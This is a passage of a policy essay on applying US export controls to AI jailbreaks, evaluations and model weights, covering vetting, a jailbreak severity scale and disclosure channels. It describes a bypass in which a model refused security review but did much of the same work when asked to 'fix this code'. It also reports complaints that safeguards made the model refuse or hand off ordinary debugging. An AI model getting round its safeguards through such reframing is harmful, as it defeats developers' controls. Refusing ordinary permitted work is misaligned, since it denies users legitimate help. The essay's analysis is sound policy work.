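Bostrom does not say what governments should do about such hazards or compare their harms with the benefits of open information. He warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an enemy who notices the attempt may conclude that the secret is valuable. If BIS put a particular evaluation on its public control list, it would draw attention to that evaluation. A confidential is-informed letter would partly avoid this problem, as long as the recipient also kept quiet.

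Supporters of control can make a more modest claim about jailbreaks, which need to stay secret only until the developer fixes the flaw. Anthropic had a new classifier ready 19 days after Amazon's warning. If the technique had been serious, each additional person who learned it during that time could have leaked it. This argument goes further than officials have, since they have not publicly proposed licensing jailbreak techniques. Secrecy also stops helping once an attacker discovers the same technique independently. Developers can't patch open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so for those models secrecy could only delay misuse.

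A jailbreak also resembles the research know-how that AI companies guard, because a person can explain either one in a conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how such know-how leaks from AI developers. It reports that better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Staff can reveal these techniques in a conference talk, in casual conversation or by leaving a screen visible. Experts consulted for the paper thought that even weak adversaries could plausibly get secrets by targeting people instead of computers.

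The deemed-export rule exists to prevent leaks of this kind. But know-how is hard to contain because it is easy to pass on. For the highest levels of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, and conclude that companies might need the government's help.

### Deemed exports in a draft treaty on superintelligence

Some AI safety researchers want to restrict research for a different reason. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than humans. It would ban training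 runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

The draft also restricts research, because a limit on computing power becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years it would be 243 times lower, so a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which monitoring begins.

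Article VIII of the draft therefore covers research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Governments would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing the research it prohibits. The commentary lists existing US laws that could help contain such work, including the deemed-export rule and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose or even use an invention. Scher and colleagues also cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment of its creation, even if a private person produced it.

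Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but argue that the risk of human extinction justifies an exception. Their proposal shows that people worried about AI safety can see deemed-export law as a useful model. It gives only limited support to controls on jailbreaks and evaluations, because Article VIII does not list them. They mention jailbreaks as evidence that developers can't yet control their models.

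The deemed-export rule is also an awkward fit for Scher and colleagues' own purpose. It lets Americans continue the research and share it with one another, while the treaty would need to stop everyone. The rule also keeps American knowledge from countries such as China, which would be a partner in enforcing the treaty. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible partly because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That reasoning doesn't extend to jailbreaks, which anyone with an account can look for.

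### Nationality as a starting point

One objection is that a passport is poor evidence of loyalty. Christakis points out that the June order did nothing about American cybercriminals but barred French and British specialists defending hospitals or power grids. He thinks officials wanted the models offline for everyone and distinguished between Americans and foreigners only because export law does, which would explain the distinction but not justify it.

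Mahmood offers a justification for licensing based on nationality, at least for Chinese citizens. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires them to cooperate with state intelligence work, and he says Chinese agents put intense pressure on citizens who do research abroad. On this view, even a researcher who is loyal to an American employer may be unable to refuse. Mahmood also cites Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who took more than 2,000 pages of material on the company's AI technology. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Even so, Mahmood's recommendations to Congress centre on security standards for AI companies, tests of their defences and protection for whistleblowers. He does not ask for a licensing rule based on nationality.

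Supporters of licensing can also reply that nationality is only a default. When the rules require a licence for a Chinese citizen, BIS can still grant one after reviewing the person and the work. Even in June, Commerce let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again after two weeks. A government that knows little about thousands of engineers needs some initial basis for judging them, and licensing lets it revise that judgment.

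The June order was a poor example of this approach because it covered every foreign person, and Mahmood's argument about Chinese law does not justify barring a Canadian. Corrections also depend on officials having the time and expertise to judge each case. Kessler told Congress that earlier administrations had "rubber-stamped" licences even for sensitive technologies, and he asked for $11.7 million and 38 new positions for technical assessments and licensing decisions.

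Licensing can correct the default rule when it excludes a harmless foreigner, but not when it admits a dangerous American or green-card holder, because neither needs a licence. For those people the government has to rely on company security and on criminal law, which usually takes effect after the secret has leaked.

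## The case for leaving it uncontrolled

Most of the people who argue against control work in computer security, a field that has spent decades arguing over who should hear about a flaw and when. They make four arguments, and someone can accept one while rejecting the rest:

- Flaws get fixed when many people can study them.
- Finding a flaw takes the same knowledge as fixing it, so a control on one also restricts the other.
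- Controls bind defenders, who obey the law, but not attackers.
- A developer or tester who expects a report to end in a shutdown has a reason not to look for flaws, or not to mention them.

### The open letter and Moussouris's essays

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for the AI security start-up Corridor, organised an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Lutnick and National Cyber Director Cairncross to lift the restrictions. The letter, *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, came out on 14 June, two days after the order. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). On 16 June, Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 signatories and Axios nearly 150. SC Media counted at least 26 current and former heads of security and 21 chief executives among the 126 people who had signed by the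 time of its count.

The letter called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. It said AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since 2025, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. The signatories did not oppose all regulation, but they wanted rules based on scientific evidence and written through a democratic process with advice from industry and academia. They also wanted developers to have time to fix a problem before the government acts.

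Zack Korman, co-founder of another AI security start-up, complained that the letter contradicted itself. If the models are not uniquely good, it is hard to see why losing them would hurt defenders so much. Both claims can be true if the models are somewhat better than their rivals, but then the order did only moderate harm.

Katie Moussouris was apparently the only signatory who had read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shown her. She also published two essays of her own, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* on 14 June and *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* on 2 July, the day after the model returned. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee for information systems and served in the US delegation that renegotiated controls on hacking software under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement through which dozens of countries coordinate their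 export rules. Her company sells help with handling reports of flaws.

### More people looking for flaws

A developer can only fix a jailbreak it knows about, and outsiders find many of them. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in less than six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using only combinations of simple techniques that were already public. They say that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

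Private contracts give some idea of what happens when testers are barred from sharing what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic reward people who find jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements that cover all their findings and have no end date. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and the agreements don't clearly allow a tester to warn the other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead. A licensing rule could also push people to post publicly, although the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

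The argument is for getting a finding to people who can act on it, not to everyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a powerful jailbreak is not safe to post openly, because criminals could use it before the developer fixes it. They favour the compromise that software companies and researchers reached long ago, in which the finder tells the affected companies privately, waits a few months and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center has brokered such arrangements since 1988. This also involves secrecy, but only temporarily, and the finder chooses whom to tell first by whether they can help with the fix.

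### One skill for attack and defence

Nobody can fix a flaw without finding it. *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics*, a flyingpenguin post by the security specialist Davi Ottenheimer, compares this to medicine, in which a doctor can't stop the bleeding without knowing where an artery runs.

Moussouris cited the bypass itself as an example. Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues, but did much of the same work when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its output into test scripts by hand. She wrote that defenders make such requests every day, and that no one could remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Stamos similarly told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, that a model that can't find flaws in code can't write secure code either.

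Moussouris denied that the requests amounted to a bypass. But she also told the Washington Examiner that Amazon's researchers had been trying to get past the guardrails, and they did get the model to do work it had just refused. Her better point is that the refusal made little sense. In her second essay, she argued that Anthropic's fix had slowed defenders down, as she had predicted, because Fable 5 now passed some ordinary debugging to a weaker model. She gives no figure for the work lost. The slowdown came from the safeguards, so it continued after the export control ended.

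Attack and defence also overlap only partly. A "proof of concept" shows that a flaw is real, and defenders use it to check their repairs. A full exploit chain is code that carries out an attack from start to finish. According to Stamos, Amazon got proofs of concept out of Fable 5, but only the Mythos models could turn them into complete attacks on their own. He would accept written rules aimed at full exploit chains, and Moussouris likewise wrote that "not all guardrails need to go". Their argument is against blocking the search for bugs, but it is compatible with restricting the later steps.

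### Who obeys the rules

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Inspectors can check serial numbers and visit a warehouse, but customers get access to an online AI model by filling in a form, and they can disguise their location with cheap software. The June order also did not stop an American from asking Fable 5 questions and forwarding the answers abroad.

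Defenders, meanwhile, lost access to Fable 5. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), a statement from security researchers who helped draft the open letter, says that many of the independent and open-source developers who rely on AI to keep up with new flaws are not US citizens. Moussouris says Chinese developers carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models. Stamos pointed to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. He placed it just behind Claude Opus 4.8 on many coding tasks and guaranteed that it could do everything that had led the government to withdraw Fable 5, but he said that nobody had yet published tests of its security skills.

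R Street overstates its case. The deemed-export rule has applied to conversations for decades, even though nothing is physically shipped. An employer can also find out which of its staff are foreign nationals and withhold a login, which weakens the institute's argument that compliance was impossible because a company can't "geofence" a foreign-born engineer in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's real difficulty was that it didn't know its customers' nationalities. Jailbreaks that customers discover present the same difficulty.

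Even an imperfect ban could delay the problem, but only briefly. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who signed the letter, expects other leading models to be no more than a few months behind and open-source ones less than a year. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, Schneier (2026) adds that the delay might be useful if society used it to decide what to do.

Some attackers also seem to need jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and to plan attacks. If those reports are right, safeguards on ordinary models hinder the group, and a ready-made technique would save it effort. The value of keeping such a technique secret then depends on how soon these groups would find it or an equivalent themselves.

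### Reasons not to look or not to tell

Controls could discourage disclosure. Amazon took a finding to the government, and about a day later Anthropic's two newest models were offline. R Street asks whether the government now has a "kill-switch" for AI companies whenever a vulnerability surfaces, whoever reports it. A developer that believes it does has reason to test less, record less and discourage its partners from calling officials. Security experts told Axios that companies might also remove abilities that defenders rely on, and Moussouris says every American developer is now under pressure to adopt oversensitive guardrails.

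Independent experts also have something to fear. Axios reported that the administration called Moussouris a "radical Democrat" after she criticised the order. Stamos, who opposed the order, took care to say that Amazon had done nothing wrong by testing the model, since Amazon runs Anthropic's models on its own computers and shares responsibility for their safety.

Companies had reasons to avoid bad news even before June. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might not document a model's risks, because the record could later help someone sue for negligence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of liability explains some of this silence, but they can't show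 that it explains xAI's.

Anthropic's actions after the order only partly fit this argument. It opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and warn other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure explains the open terms, since Anthropic's programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks remains closed. In this case, the threat of a shutdown seems to have made reporting easier. Its effect on companies' internal testing is much harder to observe, because there is no record of the tests they never ran.

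Defenders of control reply that the law can require reports and keep them confidential. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring leading AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", according to LawAI, a legal research group. LawAI argues that such duties matter most where companies would rather say nothing, though it found it unclear whether the laws covered a recent breach at the AI company Hugging Face. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for handling jailbreaks. Officials would reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, grade its severity and decide when it is safe to tell the public. The response would depend on that grade, ranging from a simple patch to cutting off public access.

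Confidentiality would protect a company from bad publicity and, if the law said so, from lawsuits, but an official who read the report could still order the model offline. CAISI and BIS belong to the same department, so a company has reason to worry that what it tells one will reach the other. The law would also need to limit what the government may do with a report, for instance by guaranteeing the company time to fix the flaw, as the open letter asked. A duty to report does nothing about flaws that a company chose not to look for, and addressing those would require a duty to test.

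Licensing the finding itself would add another obstacle. If a jailbreak were controlled technology, a tester in the United States might need a licence before emailing it to a developer's security team, because the engineer who opens the message could be a foreign national. Legislators could exempt such reports, and Moussouris says her delegation eventually won similar exemptions for defensive work under Wassenaar.

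### Objections to the power itself

R Street and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, object less to the effect on security than to the way the government used its power. R Street considers the control arbitrary because the same technique worked on GPT-5.5, yet OpenAI faced no such control. A future administration could use the same kind of letter against any company it found inconvenient, and foreign customers now have a reason to avoid American models. Published criteria applied to every developer would answer most of these objections. Senator Mark Warner takes roughly that position in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, saying that restrictions on exporting leading models may sometimes be justified, but only under clear rules and consistent standards.

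The EFF objects on free speech grounds. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) describes how the group fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and helped establish that the First Amendment protects code as speech. Noble and McSherry also suspect that the order was meant to punish Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. The EFF accepts that real cybersecurity risks may ultimately justify limited regulation, provided the rules are rational and even-handed. But clear criteria would not fully meet its concern, because a clear rule that applies to everyone can still restrict speech. That concern applies more directly to a written account of a jailbreak than to a paid online service.

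### From access to knowledge

The open letter defends the right to use a model but does not call for jailbreaks to circulate freely. Amazon's report was still unpublished on 19 June, when the Three Buddy Problem podcast episode *Katie Moussouris on the Anthropic Export-Control Mess* (2026) discussed why. The four arguments need separate testing before they can count against controls on techniques, evaluations or weights.

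The arguments against control are strongest for jailbreak techniques. The developer needs the text of a jailbreak to train a classifier against it, and rival developers need it to check their own models. But the claim that attack and defence use the same knowledge is less reliable here. It holds for "fix this code", which is ordinary defensive work. A prompt that extracts instructions for making a nerve agent helps the developers who have to block it, but it doesn't help a hospital prepare for an attack.

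The case for sharing an evaluation's methods and scores is stronger than the case for sharing its reference answers. Outsiders who can see the methods and scores may notice that a test measures the wrong thing. That benefit is already shrinking, since officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The usual argument that openness leads to quick repairs doesn't hold for the reference answers to a test on biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to produce than a software patch, which a company can often release within days of hearing about a flaw.

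The arguments against control are weakest for the weights of closed models. Testers can find and report most jailbreaks by sending prompts, without having the weights. A thief won't apply for a licence but, unlike someone looking for a jailbreak, has to break into a company or recruit an insider, and the company can make both harder. The best argument for spreading weights more widely is reliability. Stamos cites the security engineer Niels Provos, who expects companies around the world to keep an open-weight model as a backup now that Washington has shown it can switch off a closed one overnight.

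## The case for guarding weights and vetting people, not restricting findings

A third position combines the worry about theft held by supporters of control with their critics' worry about getting flaws fixed. Its supporters would guard the few things that are both decisive for an attacker and possible to contain. They would vet the people who handle those things by individual risk instead of nationality, and report flaws confidentially to whoever can fix them. These ideas come from different authors: a proposal for vetting staff, a scale that AI companies are drafting to rate the severity of jailbreaks, and several schemes for reporting jailbreaks.

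Model weights fit that description best. Few people need access to the file, and it is so large that a company can watch for attempts to move it. Jailbreaks fit it worst, since any customer may find one, and evaluations fall in between.

The deemed-export rule is a clumsy way to protect even model weights. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls, but points out that controlling a closed model's weights would restrict the developer's own foreign staff. That might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government.

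### Vetting people by what they can reach

Defence contractors and chipmakers have for decades used "technology control plans", a company's written procedures for who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. BIS already expects such a plan to include personnel screening, along with physical security, information security and training. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, Just Security, 2026) recommends that AI companies adopt these plans with one main change, which is to log prompts and outputs. Other industries log who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information on request.

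How closely a company checks someone would depend on the harm that person's access could do:

- For most employees, the company would check their status under the export rules and search for their names on government restriction lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or who run evaluations on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, would face a review of their foreign contacts.
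- The few who could copy raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something close to a security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks. The company would weigh foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability.

The review of foreign contacts comes from the State Department's arms rules. Reviewers look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, business or financial ties, and other signs that someone might pass technology on. Under that provision, nationality alone does not bar a person from access.

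The company would run the checks, ideally with government help. A week before the June letter, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the agencies keep any counterintelligence material to themselves and send the company only a recommendation.

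That arrangement would also ease a conflict with California law. Employers there that use an outside firm's investigative report on someone must tell the person what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. Khawam and Schnabel propose that Congress override these requirements for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

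BIS decides on a separate licence application for each foreign employee. The application includes a résumé, which officials assess for the risk of diversion, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work until BIS decides. With vetting, the company makes the decision, starting from the job. But vetting doesn't replace a licence where the law requires one. Exceptions already cover some technology for citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. Under the arms rules, the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for them. Khawam and Schnabel accept that companies may have to keep Chinese staff out of some weapons evaluations, though not away from the models in general.

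The proposal narrows the nationality rule without abolishing it. It also focuses on foreign employees, although checking for financial vulnerability would be just as useful for Americans, who can also have gambling debts.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

When Amazon reported its bypass in June, developers and officials had no agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic then began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software.

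Anthropic published a fuller draft after Fable 5 returned. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. If it works on only one vulnerability, it scores 0.
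- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack. A single prompt scores high, and long, skilled prompting scores low.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

The sum gives a level of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 ("None") to CJS-4 ("Critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, such as when no quick fix exists, but may not lower it.

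A jailbreak's capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell that month, when supposedly no other tool could, would rank as severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. An entry on the Commerce Control List, however, remains in force after rivals catch up, until BIS amends it.

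Anthropic has been less specific about what a score should trigger. In its June announcement, it promised to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Its example of that class was a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. It also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For anything milder, it said only that it would use the scale to calibrate its response, and it didn't propose a score at which a government should step in.

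The most recent proposal for a rating system of this kind comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose six members include all four companies named in June. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the proposed system covers capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy.

### Scoring Amazon's report

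The published facts are enough to roughly score the June bypass on Anthropic's draft. Officials have not published their own score, so the last column is based on what they said about the danger.

| Criterion | Score on the published facts | How officials might score it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0. Weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested could write the same attack demonstration. | Near 4, if the bypass gave users a way to Mythos's hacking abilities |
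| Breadth | Low. The model found several flaws but wrote attack code for only one. | Higher, until tests showed where the technique stopped working |
| Ease of weaponisation | Middling. An ordinary request worked, but the researchers turned the output into test scripts by hand. | High, since anyone can type the request |
| Discoverability | 0 while Amazon and Anthropic kept it confidential; full once the prompts were public | Full from the start, because a customer could stumble on it |

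On the published facts, the report gets a rating of CJS-0, because a zero for capability gain ends the scoring. If officials were right about capability gain, it could rate near the top of the scale, so the dispute is almost entirely about that one criterion. Anthropic judged the technique by what it had produced, while Sacks, who spoke of a cyber weapon, judged it by what it might make possible.

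Someone could test that difference by trying the technique on tasks that only Mythos can do. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no such ability. With a shared scale, both sides would have known which test to run, though they would not have had the answer within the 90 minutes that Anthropic says it had on 12 June. Officials who accepted the zero could still have argued for a higher level, because the draft lets reviewers raise a score when the criteria understate the real risk.

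The discoverability score is hard to assign here. Amazon was a trusted reporter keeping the technique secret, which suggests a score of 0. But the technique amounted to asking the model to "fix this code", and the draft gives the maximum score to anything so easy to find that it might as well be public. Once Katie Moussouris had described the prompts, the technique would have received the maximum score on either reading, though it had not changed.

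The severity scale gives a jailbreak posted on a public website the highest score for discoverability, while the EAR generally stop applying to information once it is published. Both rules make sense for their own purposes. The scale is still useful to the developer, who most urgently needs to repair the model once the jailbreak is public, but a licensing rule gives officials little control over a page that anyone can read.

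### Where a finding goes

A severity score helps only if the report reaches someone who can use it. The best-known channel is the bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they find, but few bounties cover jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Google says such problems need long-term work across disciplines, and points people to the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the "thumbs-down" button and got no acknowledgement. Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks accepts reports from anyone but doesn't pay for them.

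Companies also share findings with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* reports that in March 2025 its members signed an agreement that covers jailbreaks and other weaknesses. The Forum's later *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks. Outsiders and smaller developers are not part of that exchange.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to fill the gap. It would accept reports all year, grade them on a common scale, warn every affected company and the relevant agencies at the same time, and let the finder publish after a reasonable period for repairs. Companies would fund the rewards. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released an early piece of such a system, a free tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center.

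The federal government also has a clearinghouse, but it is for software vulnerabilities. The June executive order created it so that AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could work on them together voluntarily, according to Just Security, and the White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. It coordinates scanning, checks findings and decides which repairs come first, according to Moussouris's post "All that Glitters is Not Patched". The bugs that Fable 5 found in other people's code would belong there. The prompt that got Fable 5 to look for them is a flaw in Anthropic's safeguards, and the published descriptions of Gold Eagle do not mention jailbreaks. Anthropic has promised to report significant jailbreaks to the government separately.

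Early government access would let officials look for flaws in a model's safeguards before any customer can. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary scheme for this in early August but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress. The scheme was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, serious flaws could be missed. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, found the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

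### Could vetting become exclusion?

Many scientists distrust vetting because of the "China Initiative", under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges. C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) reports fears of a repeat now that the Pentagon is turning to automated tools to check academics' links with China. David Cattler, who until last year ran the agency that screens people for security clearances, told the outlet that such tools should support human analysts, who judge context and intent.

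Wrongly excluding researchers can also create the danger it was meant to prevent. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a researcher who loses federal funding over past affiliations still has the idea and now has a reason to take it elsewhere. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) said that China was drawing AI researchers home with recruitment programmes and coercion, and that American policies that repelled foreign talent had helped it do so.

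Other critics think vetting is too weak. In January 2026 eleven senators asked for an outright ban on Chinese citizens at the national laboratories, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs*. Like Mahmood, they pointed to Chinese security law, and they concluded that no check of a person's past is sufficient. Vetting does have this limit, since it can find existing ties but can't predict a threat against someone's parents next year. Khawam and Schnabel want continuing checks and logs for the most sensitive jobs partly for this reason. Those measures monitor what people do with their access, so they apply equally well to someone who came under pressure after being hired.

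Khawam and Schnabel agree that treating every foreigner as a presumed risk would drive talent abroad. They cite reporting that, before the June order, administration officials had considered barring foreign staff from frontier models, until companies objected. Official policy has since become somewhat more welcoming. In August, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026) reported on a plan to attract and keep leading foreign researchers in fields important to national security.

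Their proposal makes exclusion more likely, though, because it would let an agency keep its evidence secret and send the company only a recommendation. Few companies will overrule that recommendation, and the employee will have no evidence to contest. The California rules that they want Congress to override are among the few that let people see a report about themselves. Letting the employee appeal to an official who has access to the file would keep the evidence secret and give the employee some chance of correcting a mistake.

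### Companies grading themselves

The companies that drafted the severity scale sell the products it would grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but say that developers have a strong incentive to understate severity because they want to advertise how well their models resist attack. Anthropic's draft would have given the lowest possible rating to the report that led to its product being taken offline. The Frontier Model Forum is no more independent. Its executive director told Congress that its core mission is to bring the leading developers together on safety and security (Meserole, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies also planned a standards body without government oversight.

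Some features of the draft reduce the problem. The criteria are public, so an outsider with the facts can repeat the calculation, and the rule against lowering a score removes one way to bury a finding. The drafters also include Amazon, which reported the June bypass. The capability-gain criterion is more worrying, because reviewers compare a jailbreak with whatever is already available, so one careless developer can lower the scores for jailbreaks of everyone else's models. FAR.AI, the safety non-profit that Gleave leads, tested the safeguards of four leading models in July. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but an attacker could get past those on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300.

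Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting an independent expert hear appeals against a company's grade. A company that overruled the expert would need its leadership to sign off, and the decision would appear in published statistics. Their clearinghouse would go further and take grading away from the companies.

### From voluntary schemes to a statute

Companies have no obligation to act on reports they receive through voluntary channels. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, reports that in July a researcher and collaborators from CERT set out several ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's chatbots. In December the researcher complained that a jailbreak still worked and that nobody at the company was answering. The article gives only one side, but it concerns the developer with the most open programme for cyber jailbreaks.

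The government's own schemes are nominally voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) argued that the executive order had become an involuntary approval system in practice, citing the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limited release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy". Without formal rules, researchers have nothing to invoke when their emails go unanswered or developers when officials want a product taken offline.

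Both problems lead people to ask for a law. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing through the executive order alone, without an existing statutory power or a new act of Congress. Three days after the June letter, Rozenshtein wrote that Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process if Washington means to switch frontier models on and off. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for the government to have the power to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. After the controls ended, Anthropic asked for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to all frontier developers.

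Others have since proposed parts of such a law. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes a mandatory review by CAISI or independent verifiers before public release, and a model that failed could not be sold. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models. The proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, and another bill would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress when it receives a report of a serious incident. Tech Policy Press also suggests that officials could keep their test questions classified but publish the threshold for which models they review.

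Anthropic and Microsoft have a commercial interest here too, since a large company can afford a review more easily than a start-up can. But reviewing models before release would leave testers free to describe a jailbreak to colleagues of any nationality, and it would avoid most of the First Amendment problems of licensing what people write. The reviews would also need staff, and Third Way reports that observers across the political spectrum already consider CAISI short of people and money.

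## Does the law reach a jailbreak, an evaluation or access to a model?

How badly Congress needs to act depends on what existing law covers. BIS can control a disclosure only if the information or software is subject to the EAR, passing it on counts as an export, and the control list, a catch-all rule or a letter requires a licence. Model weights come closest to meeting these conditions. Using a model over the internet fits them least, although that is mainly what the June order stopped. For jailbreaks and evaluations, the answer depends on what the text contains.

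### Model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the control list as entry 4E091. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights to any country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. BIS described the target as "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", so the control did not cover models whose weights anyone could download.

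BIS also tried to block some ways around the entry. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes a companion rule for certain weights produced abroad and a warning to American cloud providers about foreign companies that might train an advanced model through a US subsidiary and then receive the weights.

The letter E in the code classed weights as technology, not software, which made them subject to the deemed-export rule. If BIS had treated them as object code, which they resemble, foreign engineers in the United States could have handled them without triggering that rule. But BIS exempted certain regular employees, so developers would not have needed a licence for at least some of their foreign staff.

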